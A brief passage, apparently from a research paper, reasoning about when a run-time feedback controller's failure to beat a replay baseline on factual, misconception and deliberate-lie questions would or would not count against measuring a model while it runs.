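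If the controller fails to beat replay only on questions about facts the model never learned, that is not evidence against feedback, because no controller can supply those facts. But if it also fails to beat replay on misconceptions and deliberate lies, where the model may well have learned the right answer, there is little reason to measure anything while the model runs.
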